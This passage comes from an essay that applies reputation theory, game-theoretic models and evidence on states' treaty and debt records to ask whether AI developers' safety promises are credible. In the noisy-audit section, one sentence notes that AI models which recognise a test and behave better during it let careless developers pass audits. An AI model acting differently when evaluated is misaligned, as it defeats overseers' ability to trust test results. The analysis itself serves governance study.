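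A much larger follow-up had mixed results. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, recruited 13,073 people for five experiments. Participants learned that somebody had entrusted 10 pence to a stranger, who had kept all the proceeds. In one experiment they could pay to compensate the victim, and in another to take money from the cheat. The price was between 0 and 10 pence, and they could check it before deciding. An observer then chose how much of another 10 pence to entrust to the participant. The researchers tripled this sum, and the participant decided what share to return. Half of the observers could take into account whether the participant had checked the price.

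| Average share | Did not check the price | Checked the price |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to helpers | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| Returned by helpers | 48.7% | 43.5% |
| Sent to punishers | 48.8% | 51.5% |
| Returned by punishers | 46.1% | 43.8% |

Only the difference in what helpers returned was statistically significant. Among people who had understood the instructions well, observers sent 68% to helpers who hadn't checked the price and 63% to those who had, a wider gap that was significant. Helping without checking the price therefore seems to be a sign of trustworthiness, though observers respond to it weakly. Punishing without checking earned no extra trust. Punishment harms somebody, and Engeler and Raihani had expected its motives to be harder to read. But only 508 participants in that experiment punished anybody, too few to rule out a modest difference in trustworthiness between those who checked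 and those who didn't.

Participants were also less likely to check the price of helping or punishing when others could see how they decided. The share who checked fell from 78% to 69% for helping and from 67% to 54% for punishing. Some people evidently avoid checking because it looks better, as an opportunist would.

These experiments provide little direct evidence about firms and states. The sums were tiny, the sessions took six or seven minutes, and a computer reported truthfully whether each participant had checked. A company's board deliberates in private, and it can hardly avoid knowing roughly what a delay will cost. Hoffman and colleagues say their explanation works only if nobody can look while appearing not to. An organisation can probably come closest to a sealed envelope by deciding in advance, under a published rule with no commercial exception, and giving the decision to people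 who aren't responsible for revenue. Outsiders would then at least notice if the company changed the rule or overruled those people. The finding about punishers is also no reason for governments to think that imposing sanctions without regard to the cost will make others trust them more.

### When nobody foresaw the case

A developer may also face a case that its promises do not mention. David Kreps, one of the economists who modelled the chain store's reputation, discussed this problem in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990). Nobody can foresee everything an employment contract might need to cover, so the two sides leave many decisions to the employer. Workers accept this if they expect the employer to use its authority fairly, and a good reputation would give the employer a reason to do so. But in the standard models, a reputation is a record of whether somebody took an action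 that was defined in advance. If nobody foresaw the case, there is no agreed action to compare with what the employer did.

Kreps argues that a firm can have a reputation for following a *principle*. People cannot predict every decision from the principle, but once a case has arisen, they can check whether the firm's decision was consistent with it. He treats a firm's culture largely as the principle it follows and how it communicates that principle to staff and outsiders.

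Suppose a developer has promised safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, and its next model turns out to be very good at persuading people to hand over their savings. Releasing the model without safeguards would break none of those specific promises. If the developer had also said that it would never release a model until it could contain the worst misuse found in testing, outsiders could hold it to that principle. But they would need to know what the tests found and roughly agree on what "contain" means.

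For this reason, Kreps thinks the principle has to be fairly simple, and people have to be able to check afterwards whether the firm applied it. A simple principle will fit some cases badly, but the firm may follow it even then, because an exception that makes sense to the managers can look like a breach to everybody else. Kreps expects firms sometimes to apply their principle where it serves no direct purpose, just to keep it clear. He also recognises that a firm can be left with a principle that no longer suits its circumstances.

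Kreps's account also helps with the problem that the people who make a promise are often not the people who have to keep it. A manager close to retirement has little future career to protect. But an owner can sell the firm, and a buyer will pay more for a name people trust, so even an owner who is about to leave has a reason to keep the firm's promises. This works for a safety promise only if a reputation for caution raises the company's price. Investors who care mainly about growth might pay more for a developer that had dropped the promise.

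Kreps offered this part of his theory as an informal argument because economists had no settled way to model events that nobody had imagined. The argument still explains why a short list of precise promises may not be enough. Such promises are easy to check but leave gaps. A principle covers those gaps, though it leaves more room to dispute what counts as keeping it.

### Is it rational to keep a promise once breaking it pays?

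Kreps's firm sticks to its principle because its reputation is worth more to it than what it would gain from an exception. Some temptations outweigh even a valuable reputation, and an AI developer, unlike a promiser with a sealed envelope, will often know when it is facing one. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether keeping the promise could be rational in that case.

David Hume described the problem in 1740 with two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each needs the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens first would promise to return the favour, but once his own corn is in, he gains nothing by helping. His neighbour expects this and doesn't help him. Both lose their harvests because they can't trust each other.

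In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argues that a rational person would choose to be someone who keeps such promises. He compares a *straightforward maximiser*, who does whatever is best for itself in each case, with a *constrained maximiser*, who cooperates even when it could gain by cheating, as long as it expects the other side to cooperate too and expects to do better than if neither did. Being a constrained maximiser is less demanding than being the committed type, because it requires no sacrifices for people one expects to cheat.

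Whether constrained or straightforward maximisers do better depends on how well people can read each other's dispositions. If everybody's disposition were obvious, constrained maximisers would cooperate with one another and nobody would cooperate with the straightforward ones. If nobody could read anyone else, straightforward maximisers would do better, because they could cheat constrained maximisers without warning. Gauthier thinks people are in between, which he calls "translucent".

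His argument can be put in numbers. Give a player 3 for cheating a cooperator, 2 when both cooperate, 1 when neither does and 0 for being cheated. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, m the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and x the chance that a straightforward maximiser manages to cheat a constrained one. A constrained maximiser can then expect

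1 + rm − (1 − r)x,

and a straightforward maximiser can expect

1 + 2rx.

A constrained maximiser does better than a straightforward one when m/x is greater than (1 + r)/r, where m is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other, x is the chance that one of them falls for a cheat, and r is the share of the population that is constrained. If half the population is constrained, m must be more than three times x. With m = 0.8 and x = 0.2, the constrained maximiser gets 1.3 and the straightforward one 1.2. If x rises to 0.3, the straightforward maximiser does better, with 1.3 against 1.25. The ratio of m to x has to exceed eleven when only one person in ten is constrained, and it has to exceed two even when almost everybody is.

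People may not be able to tell whether a stranger will cooperate. One theory holds that they can, because emotions such as sympathy make us generous and also show in ways that are hard to fake, so cooperators can find each other. But *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* reports that people failed to identify defectors from small talk. An organisation has no facial expressions to observe. Outsiders can study its documents and decisions, and former employees may talk, but it can write its documents with readers in mind.

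The main objection to Gauthier is that the disposition is worth having, but this does not make each act that follows from it rational. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a man whose family is threatened by an armed robber. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so the robber's threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Likewise, Gauthier may have shown only that it is rational to make oneself someone who will later act irrationally. When the time comes to keep a burdensome promise, one has already received the benefits of being trusted.

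Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) casts doubt on whether one can make the promise sincerely. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You will have the money before the time comes to drink, and you are free to change your mind. You know tonight that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, so Kavka doubts that you can form the intention at all. If he is right, somebody who always judges each case afresh cannot sincerely promise to do what they know they will have no reason to do.

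Gauthier later changed his theory. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argues that it is rational to keep a promise if doing so still leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Suppose a developer gained 5 because people believed its promise to wait, and would now lose 3 by waiting. It would gain more by breaking the promise, but it should wait because it would still be 2 better off than if it had promised nothing. If it would lose 8 by waiting, it need not wait under Gauthier's test. The test also explains why it is hard to justify carrying out a threat that has failed, since doing so usually leaves you worse off than if you had never made the threat. Michael Bratman, a philosopher who studies planning, has objected that a farmer whose corn is already in can choose only among the options that remain, and he can no longer choose whether to receive the help he was given.

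People can decide whether to rely on a promise without settling this dispute. They need to know whether the promiser will keep its word, even if a philosopher would call that irrational. The drug in Parfit's story works because the man cannot reconsider until it wears off. If a company's managers can rewrite its policy in an afternoon, their sincerity when they wrote it offers much less protection.

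### Rigid rules and discretion

A rule that nobody can reconsider will sometimes require the wrong thing. Judging each case avoids this but creates other problems. People predict the exceptions and act on them, as the house builders did in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. Outsiders may also be unable to tell a good reason for an exception from an excuse. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) models this second problem.

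An everyday example is two flatmates who share the cleaning. If each cleans when they honestly think it is their turn, nobody has to scrub the bathroom while ill. But when one claims to be overwhelmed with work, the other can't tell whether it is true. A fixed rota removes this doubt because anyone who misses their day has broken the rule, but it sometimes makes a sick person clean.

In the model, people first decide whether to contribute to a common project and then meet others who decide whether to trust them. Contributing normally costs γ, but in times of genuine hardship it costs more than it is worth to everybody together. Somebody who fails to contribute without good reason can still pass off the failure as hardship with probability ε. The next person's trust is worth b, and δ is again the discount factor, which differs from person to person. Under a *flexible* norm, people forgive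 anyone who appears to have a good excuse, so shirking loses the next person's trust only with probability 1 − ε. Somebody in normal circumstances will therefore contribute only if

δ ≥ γ/((1 − ε)b).

Under a *rigid* norm no excuse counts, and the condition is the easier one δ ≥ γ/b.

Suppose γ = 0.5, b = 2 and false excuses work 30% of the time. People then contribute under the flexible norm if their patience, δ, is at least 0.36, and under the rigid norm if it is at least 0.25. Those with δ between these thresholds are opportunists who contribute only when excuses are useless. But the rigid norm also makes very patient people contribute during hardship. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a person who does so gives up 2 to produce a benefit of only 0.75, a net loss of 1.25.

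The flexible norm also breaks down if false excuses become too common. In the same example, trusting somebody is worthwhile only if they are at least 50% likely to honour the trust. Suppose 70% of people are patient enough to do so, hardship strikes 20% of the time, and 15% of people would shirk in normal circumstances. Then 59% of those who appear to have a good excuse are trustworthy, so it makes sense to forgive them. If false excuses work 45% of the time, more people will try them. If the share of shirkers rose to 25%, only 48% of those with an apparent excuse would be trustworthy, and observers would do better to forgive no one. A rigid norm can often still work then, although it too fails if people are impatient enough.

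Lie-Panis and colleagues expect flexible rules among friends and family, and where hardship is easy to verify, and rigid rules among strangers. They stress that their assumptions do not match any particular real interaction, but AI developers look more like the strangers. When a developer explains that its safeguards were good enough, or that a rival was about to release something worse, outsiders usually can't check, which favours rigid promises. But rigidity can also do much more harm in a developer's case than in a flatmate's, because a rule that holds back a careful company may leave the most advanced models to careless ones. The dispute over whether Anthropic should have kept its pledge to pause is largely about this trade-off.

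Keeping to a principle can also harm people other than the promiser. Hoffman and colleagues point out that people who refuse even to consider a trade-off gain trust, while society suffers from the bad policies that result. Yoeli's example is a ban on selling organs, which lets its supporters show that they are trustworthy but harms people who need a kidney. A developer that refuses to weigh the case for an early release gains trust in the same way, and some of the harm may fall on patients or researchers who could have used the model.

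A published escape clause can reduce these drawbacks, as long as outsiders can check whether its condition has been met. Independent audits would also help by making false excuses less likely to succeed. Outsiders can safely allow a developer more discretion when they are better able to verify its reasons.

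## When does reputation fail to hold a promise in place?

Outsiders can rarely check a developer's conduct as well as the simplest reputation models assume. In the keep-or-break game, the audience saw every breach. A regulator is more likely to see an auditor's report, which may be favorable even though the developer broke its promises, or critical even though it kept them.

### Noisy evidence

Mailath adds this kind of noise to the game. The audience sees a good signal with probability p if the promiser kept its word, and with a lower probability q if it did not. If nobody thinks the promiser might be a committed type, the most that a patient promiser can average per period is

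2 − (1 − p)/(p − q).

Without noise, the limit was 2. The limit is lower with noise because the audience has to punish bad signals by withdrawing trust for a while, and some bad signals come from promisers that kept their word. A breach gains the promiser 1 and raises the chance of a bad signal by p − q, so the penalty for a bad signal has to be at least 1/(p − q) to deter a breach. A promiser that keeps its word still suffers that penalty with probability 1 − p.

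Suppose the signal is the result of an audit, and a developer that tests its models properly gets a clean report 90% of the time (p = 0.9).

| Chance of a clean report after a breach (q) | Penalty needed | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 1 |

In the last row, false alarms would cancel the entire benefit of being trusted, so the developer does no better than if nobody ever trusted it. AI models that recognise a test and behave better during it raise q, because a careless developer's model then passes too.

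The promiser can do better if the audience thinks it might be committed. Mailath reports that a very patient promiser is still guaranteed a payoff close to 2, despite the noise. But Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that an opportunist cannot keep such a reputation forever, because in every equilibrium the audience eventually learns that it is an opportunist.

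To see why, suppose an opportunist kept its word every time, exactly as a committed type would. The signals would then carry no information about its type, so a bad one would do its reputation no harm, and it would have no reason to keep its word. It must therefore break its promises now and then. No single signal exposes it, but bad ones come slightly more often than they would from a committed type, and over enough periods the audience notices. A developer that trimmed its safety testing a little before each release might pass as principled for ten models and be unable to by the fiftieth. (This argument covers only the simplest equilibria, but the proof covers them all.)

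The result depends on noise. If the audience saw every breach, an opportunist could imitate the committed type indefinitely, because a single lapse would expose it. The result is consistent with the guarantee, which concerns the promiser's payoff as calculated at the start. A patient opportunist may profit from its reputation for a long time before the audience recognizes what it is. Trust can survive even then, because the threat of losing it can still deter the promiser from breaking its promises, though the promiser's payoff can no longer exceed the limits in the table.

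### Records that the promiser can erase

An opportunist may also be able to remove the evidence of a broken promise. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models an honest type that always keeps its word and never erases anything, and an opportunist that loses less by erasing a breach than it would have lost by keeping the promise. The audience sees what remains on the record, but not how much is missing or how long the promiser has been active.

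In Pei's model, a promiser gets a payoff of 1 if audiences trust it and it keeps its word, and 0 if nobody trusts it and it breaks its word. If promisers last long enough on average, an opportunist gets at most (1 − δ)c/δ in any equilibrium, where c is the amount by which erasing a breach lowers its payoff. With c = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, that is about 0.06. An honest promiser with the same payoffs gets no more, and this holds even if opportunists are very rare.

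Erasing a breach makes a record shorter but no worse, so a promiser can show its honesty only through the length of its record. If honest promisers last a long time, audiences expect long records and are suspicious of short ones, including every newcomer's. The time it takes to win full trust therefore grows with the expected lifespan. An opportunist will not wait that long, because it can always hold its position by breaking its word and erasing the breach. It keeps its word only if each addition to its record quickly brings more trust. When lifespans are long, trust grows too slowly for that, and some opportunists give up at the start and leave their first breach on the record. They would do this only if building a reputation were worth little.

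In the temptation condition, it made no difference whether δ was high because the promiser was patient or because it was likely to survive. But in Pei's model, a longer expected life makes it harder for a newcomer to gain trust. The audience still does about as well as it would if it could tell honest promisers from opportunists and the opportunists always broke their word. Honest promisers bear most of the loss, because they get almost nothing for their honesty.

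Companies do behave like this when they can. Pei cites a finding that 99.3% of reviews on eBay are positive, although far more than 0.7% of buyers complain to customer service. *Names and Reputations* reports that a plumbing firm whose record of complaints was one standard deviation above average was 133.2% more likely to change its name.

An AI developer that quietly rewrites its published safety policy does something similar. If it drops a promise shortly before it would have had to keep it, somebody who reads only the current version will see no sign of the promise. But researchers and journalists save old versions, so outsiders can often count the changes, which the audience in Pei's model cannot do. A rewrite also changes the standard while leaving the conduct visible. Rewriting may be worse than erasing in one respect. Pei notes that if a promiser could easily turn a bad entry into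 a good one, an opportunist would never keep its word, and a company comes close to this if it can redefine a breach as compliance without anybody noticing. Pei's model fits internal test results better. If a developer runs ten tests and publishes only the seven that went well, outsiders may never learn that it ran ten.

### Why forgetting can help

Losing part of a record does not always weaken a reputation. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023), each audience sees only how often the promiser kept and broke its word in the last K periods. A patient promiser can still secure roughly the payoff it would get from binding itself to keep its word, even if K is 1. Unlike a promiser who can erase entries, this one cannot get rid of a recent breach, because good and bad entries alike disappear only with time.

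The result requires the temptation to break a promise to be smaller when the audience trusts the promiser than when it does not. (In the keep-or-break game the temptation is 1 either way, so the result narrowly excludes that game.) Under this condition, if a promiser finds it worthwhile to rebuild its reputation while people distrust it, it finds it even more worthwhile to keep its word once they trust it. Running down a good reputation and restoring it later is never worthwhile, so a promiser with a clean recent record is very unlikely to be about to break its word.

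Short memories can serve the audience better than long ones. Suppose audiences remember twenty periods, and an opportunist breaks its word once in every twenty. Anyone who sees that breach knows the opportunist is not committed to its promises. But the chance of another breach today is only about one in twenty, so it still makes sense to trust, and the breach goes unpunished. If audiences remember only two periods and the opportunist breaks its word in every second one, the chance is one in two, which makes trust much harder to justify. Pei shows that audiences do almost as well as possible in every equilibrium only if the memory length, K, is below some limit. By this logic, a regulator that judged a developer on its last two releases might hold it to its promises better than one that weighed a single lapse against nineteen good releases.

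Reputation works less well when people copy one another's choices. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, studies buyers who see what all earlier buyers chose but only a few of the seller's own actions. Distrust can then last a very long time, because each buyer sees that the previous ones stayed away. Businesses that choose an AI supplier mainly because others use it are in a similar position. Pei finds that inspecting a small random share of products and certifying the good ones can solve the problem if sellers cannot forge the certificates, but that announcing only which products failed does not.

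### Rivals that also plan ahead

The guarantee for patient promisers assumes that each audience cares only about the present. That may be roughly true of a developer's customers, but rival governments have to deal with each other for decades. A short-sighted audience trusts as soon as it expects the promiser to keep its word, but a far-sighted one may still hold back because it also considers how trusting today will affect its treatment later.

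Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, identified games in which the guarantee still holds. In these games, the strategy one player would most like to commit to leaves the other with no more than it could have secured against a hostile opponent. If the first player is patient enough, it gets at least what it would have got by committing. This is because the second player has nothing further to lose, so fear of later punishment cannot keep it from making its best reply.

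Many threats have this structure, but promises usually don't. In the keep-or-break game, an audience that trusts a kept promise gets 3 but could secure only 1 against a promiser determined to hurt it, so it could lose 2 in every period if the relationship goes wrong. Schmidt's result therefore supports a state's reputation for retaliating more than its reputation for restraint.

Atakan and Ekmekci (2008), in *Reputation with Long Run Players*, use an example from Cripps and Thomas to show how badly reputation can fail when both sides are equally patient. Two players each get 1 if both cooperate and almost nothing otherwise, and the second thinks the first may be committed to cooperating. Even so, there are equilibria in which both do very badly. The first player nearly always cooperates but occasionally fails to, so its reputation improves very slowly. If the second player cooperates at one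 of those moments, it will get close to nothing from then on. A player who cared only about today would take that risk, since cooperation will probably work, but a patient player may decide that a small chance of lasting harm outweighs today's gain. In the same way, a government might think that its rival would probably respect a limit on training large models, and still refuse to go first.

Atakan and Ekmekci show that the guarantee returns in this example if the first player moves after seeing what the second has done. If the first player then punished a cooperative move, it would immediately lose both that day's gain and a chance to improve its reputation, so the second player need not fear being punished for cooperating. Rivals may therefore do better by taking visible steps in turn than by deciding in secret at the same time.

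Reputation can also delay agreement when both sides may be committed to different terms. Suppose agreement is worth 2 to the side that gets its preferred terms and 1 to the other. If each side has some reputation for never giving way, the game becomes a war of attrition in which both get nothing until one yields. Two states that each insisted on their own system for inspecting data centres could lose years this way, although both would be better off with either system than with none.

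### An honest expert who drives clients away

Wanting to look good makes an actor behave better in most reputation models, but in the model in *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) it destroys everything that both sides stood to gain. *Lecture 10* (Wolitzky, 2024) presents that paper's example of a car mechanic. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth u to the motorist and the wrong one costs w, which is more than u. An honest mechanic shares the motorists' interests, but a bad one replaces every engine. Future motorists see which repairs the mechanic made, but not which ones the cars needed.

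1. If the mechanic replaces enough engines in a row, say a hundred, motorists will think it too likely that he is bad, and nobody will hire him again.
2. An honest mechanic who has replaced 99 therefore gives the next car a tune-up even if it needs an engine, to prove that he isn't bad.
3. The next motorist can foresee this, so he stays away after 99 engines.
4. That makes 98 the point at which an honest mechanic has to protect his name, so motorists stay away then too, and so on down to the first car.

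If motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, they never hire this one, whose honesty is uncertain, once his discount factor exceeds (u + w)/(2u + w), however rare bad mechanics are. With u = 1 and w = 2, the threshold is 0.75. Without that assumption about hiring, he may get some work, but his payoff still shrinks towards zero as he becomes more patient. In the earlier models, patience made promises easier to keep, but here it gives the mechanic a stronger reason to do the wrong repair.

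An auditor of AI models could face the same problem. Suppose some auditors recommend delaying every model because delays bring them more paid testing. An honest auditor that happens to test several dangerous models in a row then has a reason to approve the next one, even if it is dangerous, to avoid looking like one of those auditors. Developers that want sound advice will expect this and may stop asking for it.

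Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, found that the problem depends on two main conditions. Clients must be free to stay away, and anything the expert does that would attract them must carry some risk of looking like the work of a bad expert. Letting clients see how the repairs turned out does not help unless that information is perfectly accurate. Having enough experts who are committed to doing the right thing does help, but when both committed and bad experts are rare, the committed ones must be far more common than the bad ones. A law requiring AI audits would remove the first condition, since developers could no longer choose to go without an auditor.

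Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can also be avoided when everybody, clients included, has long-run objectives. Motorists who will need many repairs have a reason to try a mechanic they are unsure about and learn what he is like, while those who need only one repair leave that risk to somebody else.

### A race with a finish line

Losing people's trust matters only to an actor that will need it later. Some people in AI expect that the first developer or state with a sufficiently powerful system will gain an irreversible lead, perhaps because the system would speed up its owner's research. An actor that believed this could expect not to need its rivals' trust after winning, and one that expected to lose permanently would also have little reason to protect its reputation, because it would have little future left.

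The temptation condition shows how much difference even a modest chance of outright victory can make. Take again the promiser with δ = 0.9 that resists any one-off gain of up to 9. Suppose breaking its word brings an ordinary gain of 1, but also has a probability h of winning the race. Victory would be worth 50, and later distrust would no longer matter. The promiser keeps its word only if

1 + 50h ≤ 9(1 − h),

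which means that h can be no more than about 0.136. A 14% chance of winning is enough to make it break its word.

A developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model is therefore weakest when the contest seems nearly decided, which is also when models are likely to be most dangerous. The promises it kept before anyone thought winning was close give little reassurance that it will keep this one then.

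But the race may have no such finish. A rival a few months behind can catch up, copy the leader's methods or hire its staff. A developer with the best model in the world still needs chips, electricity, customers and a government's permission to operate, and a leading state still needs allies and trade. If being first brings only a temporary advantage, the promiser has a future to protect and the ordinary condition applies. Even if the race has a finish, people may not know when it will come, whereas the chain store's threats unravelled only because everybody knew which town was the last.

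This counter-argument works only if the decision-makers accept it. If a company's leaders believe the next model could settle the contest, their reputation will restrain them less, even if they are wrong. Outsiders who know the leaders believe this also have reason to discount the company's promises well before the contest supposedly ends. Leaders are harder to talk out of this belief if they expect AI to do most AI research, because a small lead could then keep growing.

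### New management

A company's future can also matter less to the people running it if they are about to leave, and their successors may not share their principles. But Cripps and colleagues suggest that a possible change of leadership can also help a reputation last, because a lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing people's doubts about who they are dealing with.

Wolitzky explains the point with a model by Mailath and Samuelson, in which a firm is either competent or inept. A competent firm can make an effort, which makes good results more likely, while an inept one never does. In each period, the firm's type is redrawn with probability λ, as if new managers had taken over.

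- If λ is 0, so that the firm never changes, a long run of good results makes its reputation so secure that one bad result hardly matters. It can then safely stop trying. Customers foresee this, so a good reputation loses its value and the firm has no reason to make an effort at the start either.
- If λ is 1, the firm's past results reveal nothing about its present managers, so they gain nothing by trying.
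- If λ is in between and effort is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always tries, because a bad result always leads customers to wonder whether the managers have changed.

The model also has an equilibrium in which the firm never makes an effort and customers expect none. But it suggests that a developer whose board and chief executive could change has to keep proving itself, while a developer that replaced them every year would have no useful record.

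Kreps had argued that the chance to sell an established name keeps departing owners honest. Mailath and Samuelson also studied such sales. In their model, competent newcomers tend to buy middling reputations and improve them, but some inept newcomers buy excellent reputations and damage them.

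## Do states pay a price for breaking their word?

Political scientists can use two centuries of government records on threats, loans, alliances and treaties to check whether states that broke their word suffered for it. They study two kinds of reputation. A state's reputation for *resolve* is what others believe about its willingness to risk war to get what it wants, and matters mainly for threats. Its reputation for *reliability* is what others believe about whether it will keep its promises. Most of the early research was about resolve, as was the best-known sceptical work.

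### The case against reputation

Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and International Politics*, studied a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He draws on psychology to argue that leaders attribute an adversary's behavior to circumstances when they welcome it and to character when they dislike it. If an adversary backs down, they attribute this to something like a weak military position and don't expect it to back down next time. If it stands firm, they attribute this to its character. An adversary can therefore gain a reputation for resolve but not for weakness. If people judge promises in the same way, a partner would attribute a kept promise to circumstances and a broken one to character, so a promiser could easily lose trust but would struggle to earn it.

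Press (2005), in *Calculating Credibility*, examined the crises before the Second World War, the confrontations over Berlin in the 1950s and 1960s, and the Cuban missile crisis. He argues that leaders believe a threat when the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. Press finds that German leaders in the 1930s judged British and French threats by the military balance, not by how often Britain and France had kept their commitments. They believed the threats while the balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. The 1930s crises gave appeasement its bad name, so they are where one would most expect a record of giving way to matter.

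Press's view resembles the theory that a promiser keeps its word only for fear of losing trust, no matter how many promises it has kept before. If he is right about promises as well as threats, outsiders should ask what a developer would lose by releasing a model early, and give little weight to how many times it has waited before.

### Are states that back down challenged more often?

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that the sceptics looked for evidence of reputation too late, during crises. A state's past conduct affects what others think its interests are, and they have usually drawn that conclusion before a crisis begins. During the crisis, they talk about new information, such as troop movements. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister had concluded from Britain's conduct, from Suez in 1956 to Rhodesia, that Britain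 would negotiate and not fight. A historian who studied only the weeks after the invasion would find no direct evidence of this reasoning.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore looked at which states faced challenges in the first place. They used a dataset of 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats to war. For each pair of states in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other, and whether the target had recently yielded in a dispute without using force. They gave recent retreats more weight than old ones and ignored any more than ten years old. They also controlled for power, distance, alliances, democracy and, in most of the analysis, how many disputes the target had recently been in.

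| Comparison | Chance of facing a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding for ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the state it had yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, compared with not doing so for ten years | More than 15 times as high for a new territorial challenge |
| No victory by force for ten years, compared with one last year | 50% higher |

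The second row is the hardest for the sceptics to explain, because it suggests that onlookers learn from disputes they took no part in. But a state may back down because its army is in disarray, and its neighbours can see that without consulting its record. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo repeated the analysis within the same pairs of states and still found an effect, so lasting differences between pairs cannot explain it. A temporary weakness could still have caused both the retreat and the next challenge.

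The two sides partly agree. Press accepts that reputation would matter if leaders used an adversary's record to judge its interests. Pfundstein Chamberlain, replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks, denies that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another, but agrees that its record probably influences potential adversaries. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review of more recent books, describes them as a step toward consensus that reputation matters, though more in some conditions than others.

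### What lenders do after a default

Government debt is a closer match for the promises that concern AI governance, because a government that borrows abroad makes a promise it will later be tempted to break. Tomz (2007) studied international lending across three centuries and found that reputation consistently guided both lending and repayment. He found surprisingly few signs that governments repaid because they feared punishment. Creditors had not forced them to pay by threatening military action, imposing trade sanctions or agreeing among themselves to cut off defaulters.

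Creditors find it hard to organise joint punishment of a state that defaults, since each would like the others to bear the expense. But a lender who expects another default can refuse a loan, or charge more for it, without any agreement with other lenders.

In Tomz's theory, investors raise or lower their opinion of a government when it acts contrary to their expectations. Repaying during a depression therefore improves a government's standing more than repaying during a boom.

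Countries that default can often borrow again, but at higher interest rates. The American Institute for Economic Research describes a study of two centuries of government bonds sold to foreign investors. By the study's count, 60 countries were "serial defaulters", meaning they had defaulted on foreign debt at least twice since 1815 or spent long periods in default. Investors still earned an average real return of 6.8% a year on the bonds studied, about four percentage points more than on British or American government debt, mainly because of high interest payments. Riskier countries' debt returned more. Not all of the extra interest is a penalty for past defaults, since lenders also charge for the risk that war or a weak economy will cause another.

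The penalty may also fade. *Reputation and Sovereign Default* presents a theoretical model in which lenders do not know whether a government is the committed type or an opportunist. A government that has just defaulted pays a high interest rate, which falls the longer it goes without defaulting again. In the chain-store models, by contrast, a single lapse permanently destroys the reputation.

Lenders can charge a state slightly more interest when its record gets slightly worse. The public has no similarly small penalty to impose when an AI developer weakens a safety promise. People can press for a law, and customers and staff can leave, but these are larger steps that they may not take over a small breach.

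### Do allies forgive?

An alliance is a promise to help in a war, and governments sometimes break it. *Previous commitments & future promises* (Kimball and Alatassi, 2009) cites an estimate by Leeds, Long and Mitchell that states did what their alliances required in 74.5% of the cases where the terms applied.

Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, studied alliances because earlier research on crises had struggled to separate the effect of reputation from the reasons states got into crises. Alliance treaties also make each member's commitments public, so others can compare its conduct with them. He found that leaders who had violated an alliance were less likely to form new ones, and that a record with allies affected a state's involvement in disputes. Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, used alliance data from 1816 to 2000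 and found that states with a reputation for upholding their agreements were significantly more likely to join later alliances.

Kimball and Alatassi doubted that violators suffer much. They checked whether 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950 later formed another. Of the 18 that had violated an alliance, 17 did so (94%), compared with 31 of the 42 that had not (74%). Breaking an alliance therefore looks harmless or even helpful. But Kimball and Alatassi counted any new alliance over the following half-century, while Gibler's claim was about a leader's chances of forming one while in office. Major powers also break alliances more often than minor ones and are more attractive allies, so a simple count like this one could hide a penalty for violators.

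States that break their word may face worse terms in their next alliance. Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, compare a state choosing allies to an investor who spreads money across risky bonds. They identified 71 violations of two-member alliances between 1919 and 1989. When a state gained a new alliance, each past violation made it about 4% more likely that the alliance would have three or more members, which left members less dependent on any one ally. States with unreliable allies also signed more two-member alliances as insurance. In the larger alliances, the less reliable members tended to be militarily stronger, which helps explain why other states wanted them as allies. Narang and LeVeck also cite Mattes, who found that states write more precise treaties, with more joint military institutions, when a partner has broken its word before.

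Partners also consider the circumstances of a breach. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, found that states were more willing to ally with those that had broken their word in "harder times", when many states were abandoning their allies, than with those that had done so in "easier times", when few were. A breach that almost anyone would have committed is weak evidence about the party that committed it. If several AI developers weakened their safety policies within a few months, each would probably lose less trust than a developer that did so alone, even if the public was no safer.

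Morse and Pratt (2019) describe how a state that has broken a rule presents the breach in ways that limit the damage, while journalists, campaigners and rival politicians try to put more of the blame on the state. How much reputation it loses depends partly on whose account people accept.

### Would they have kept the promise anyway?

Most states comply with most of the treaties they sign. They may comply because they promised to, or because they sign only treaties that ask for little more than they already planned to do. Researchers call the second possibility a *selection* problem. The best-known argument about it concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

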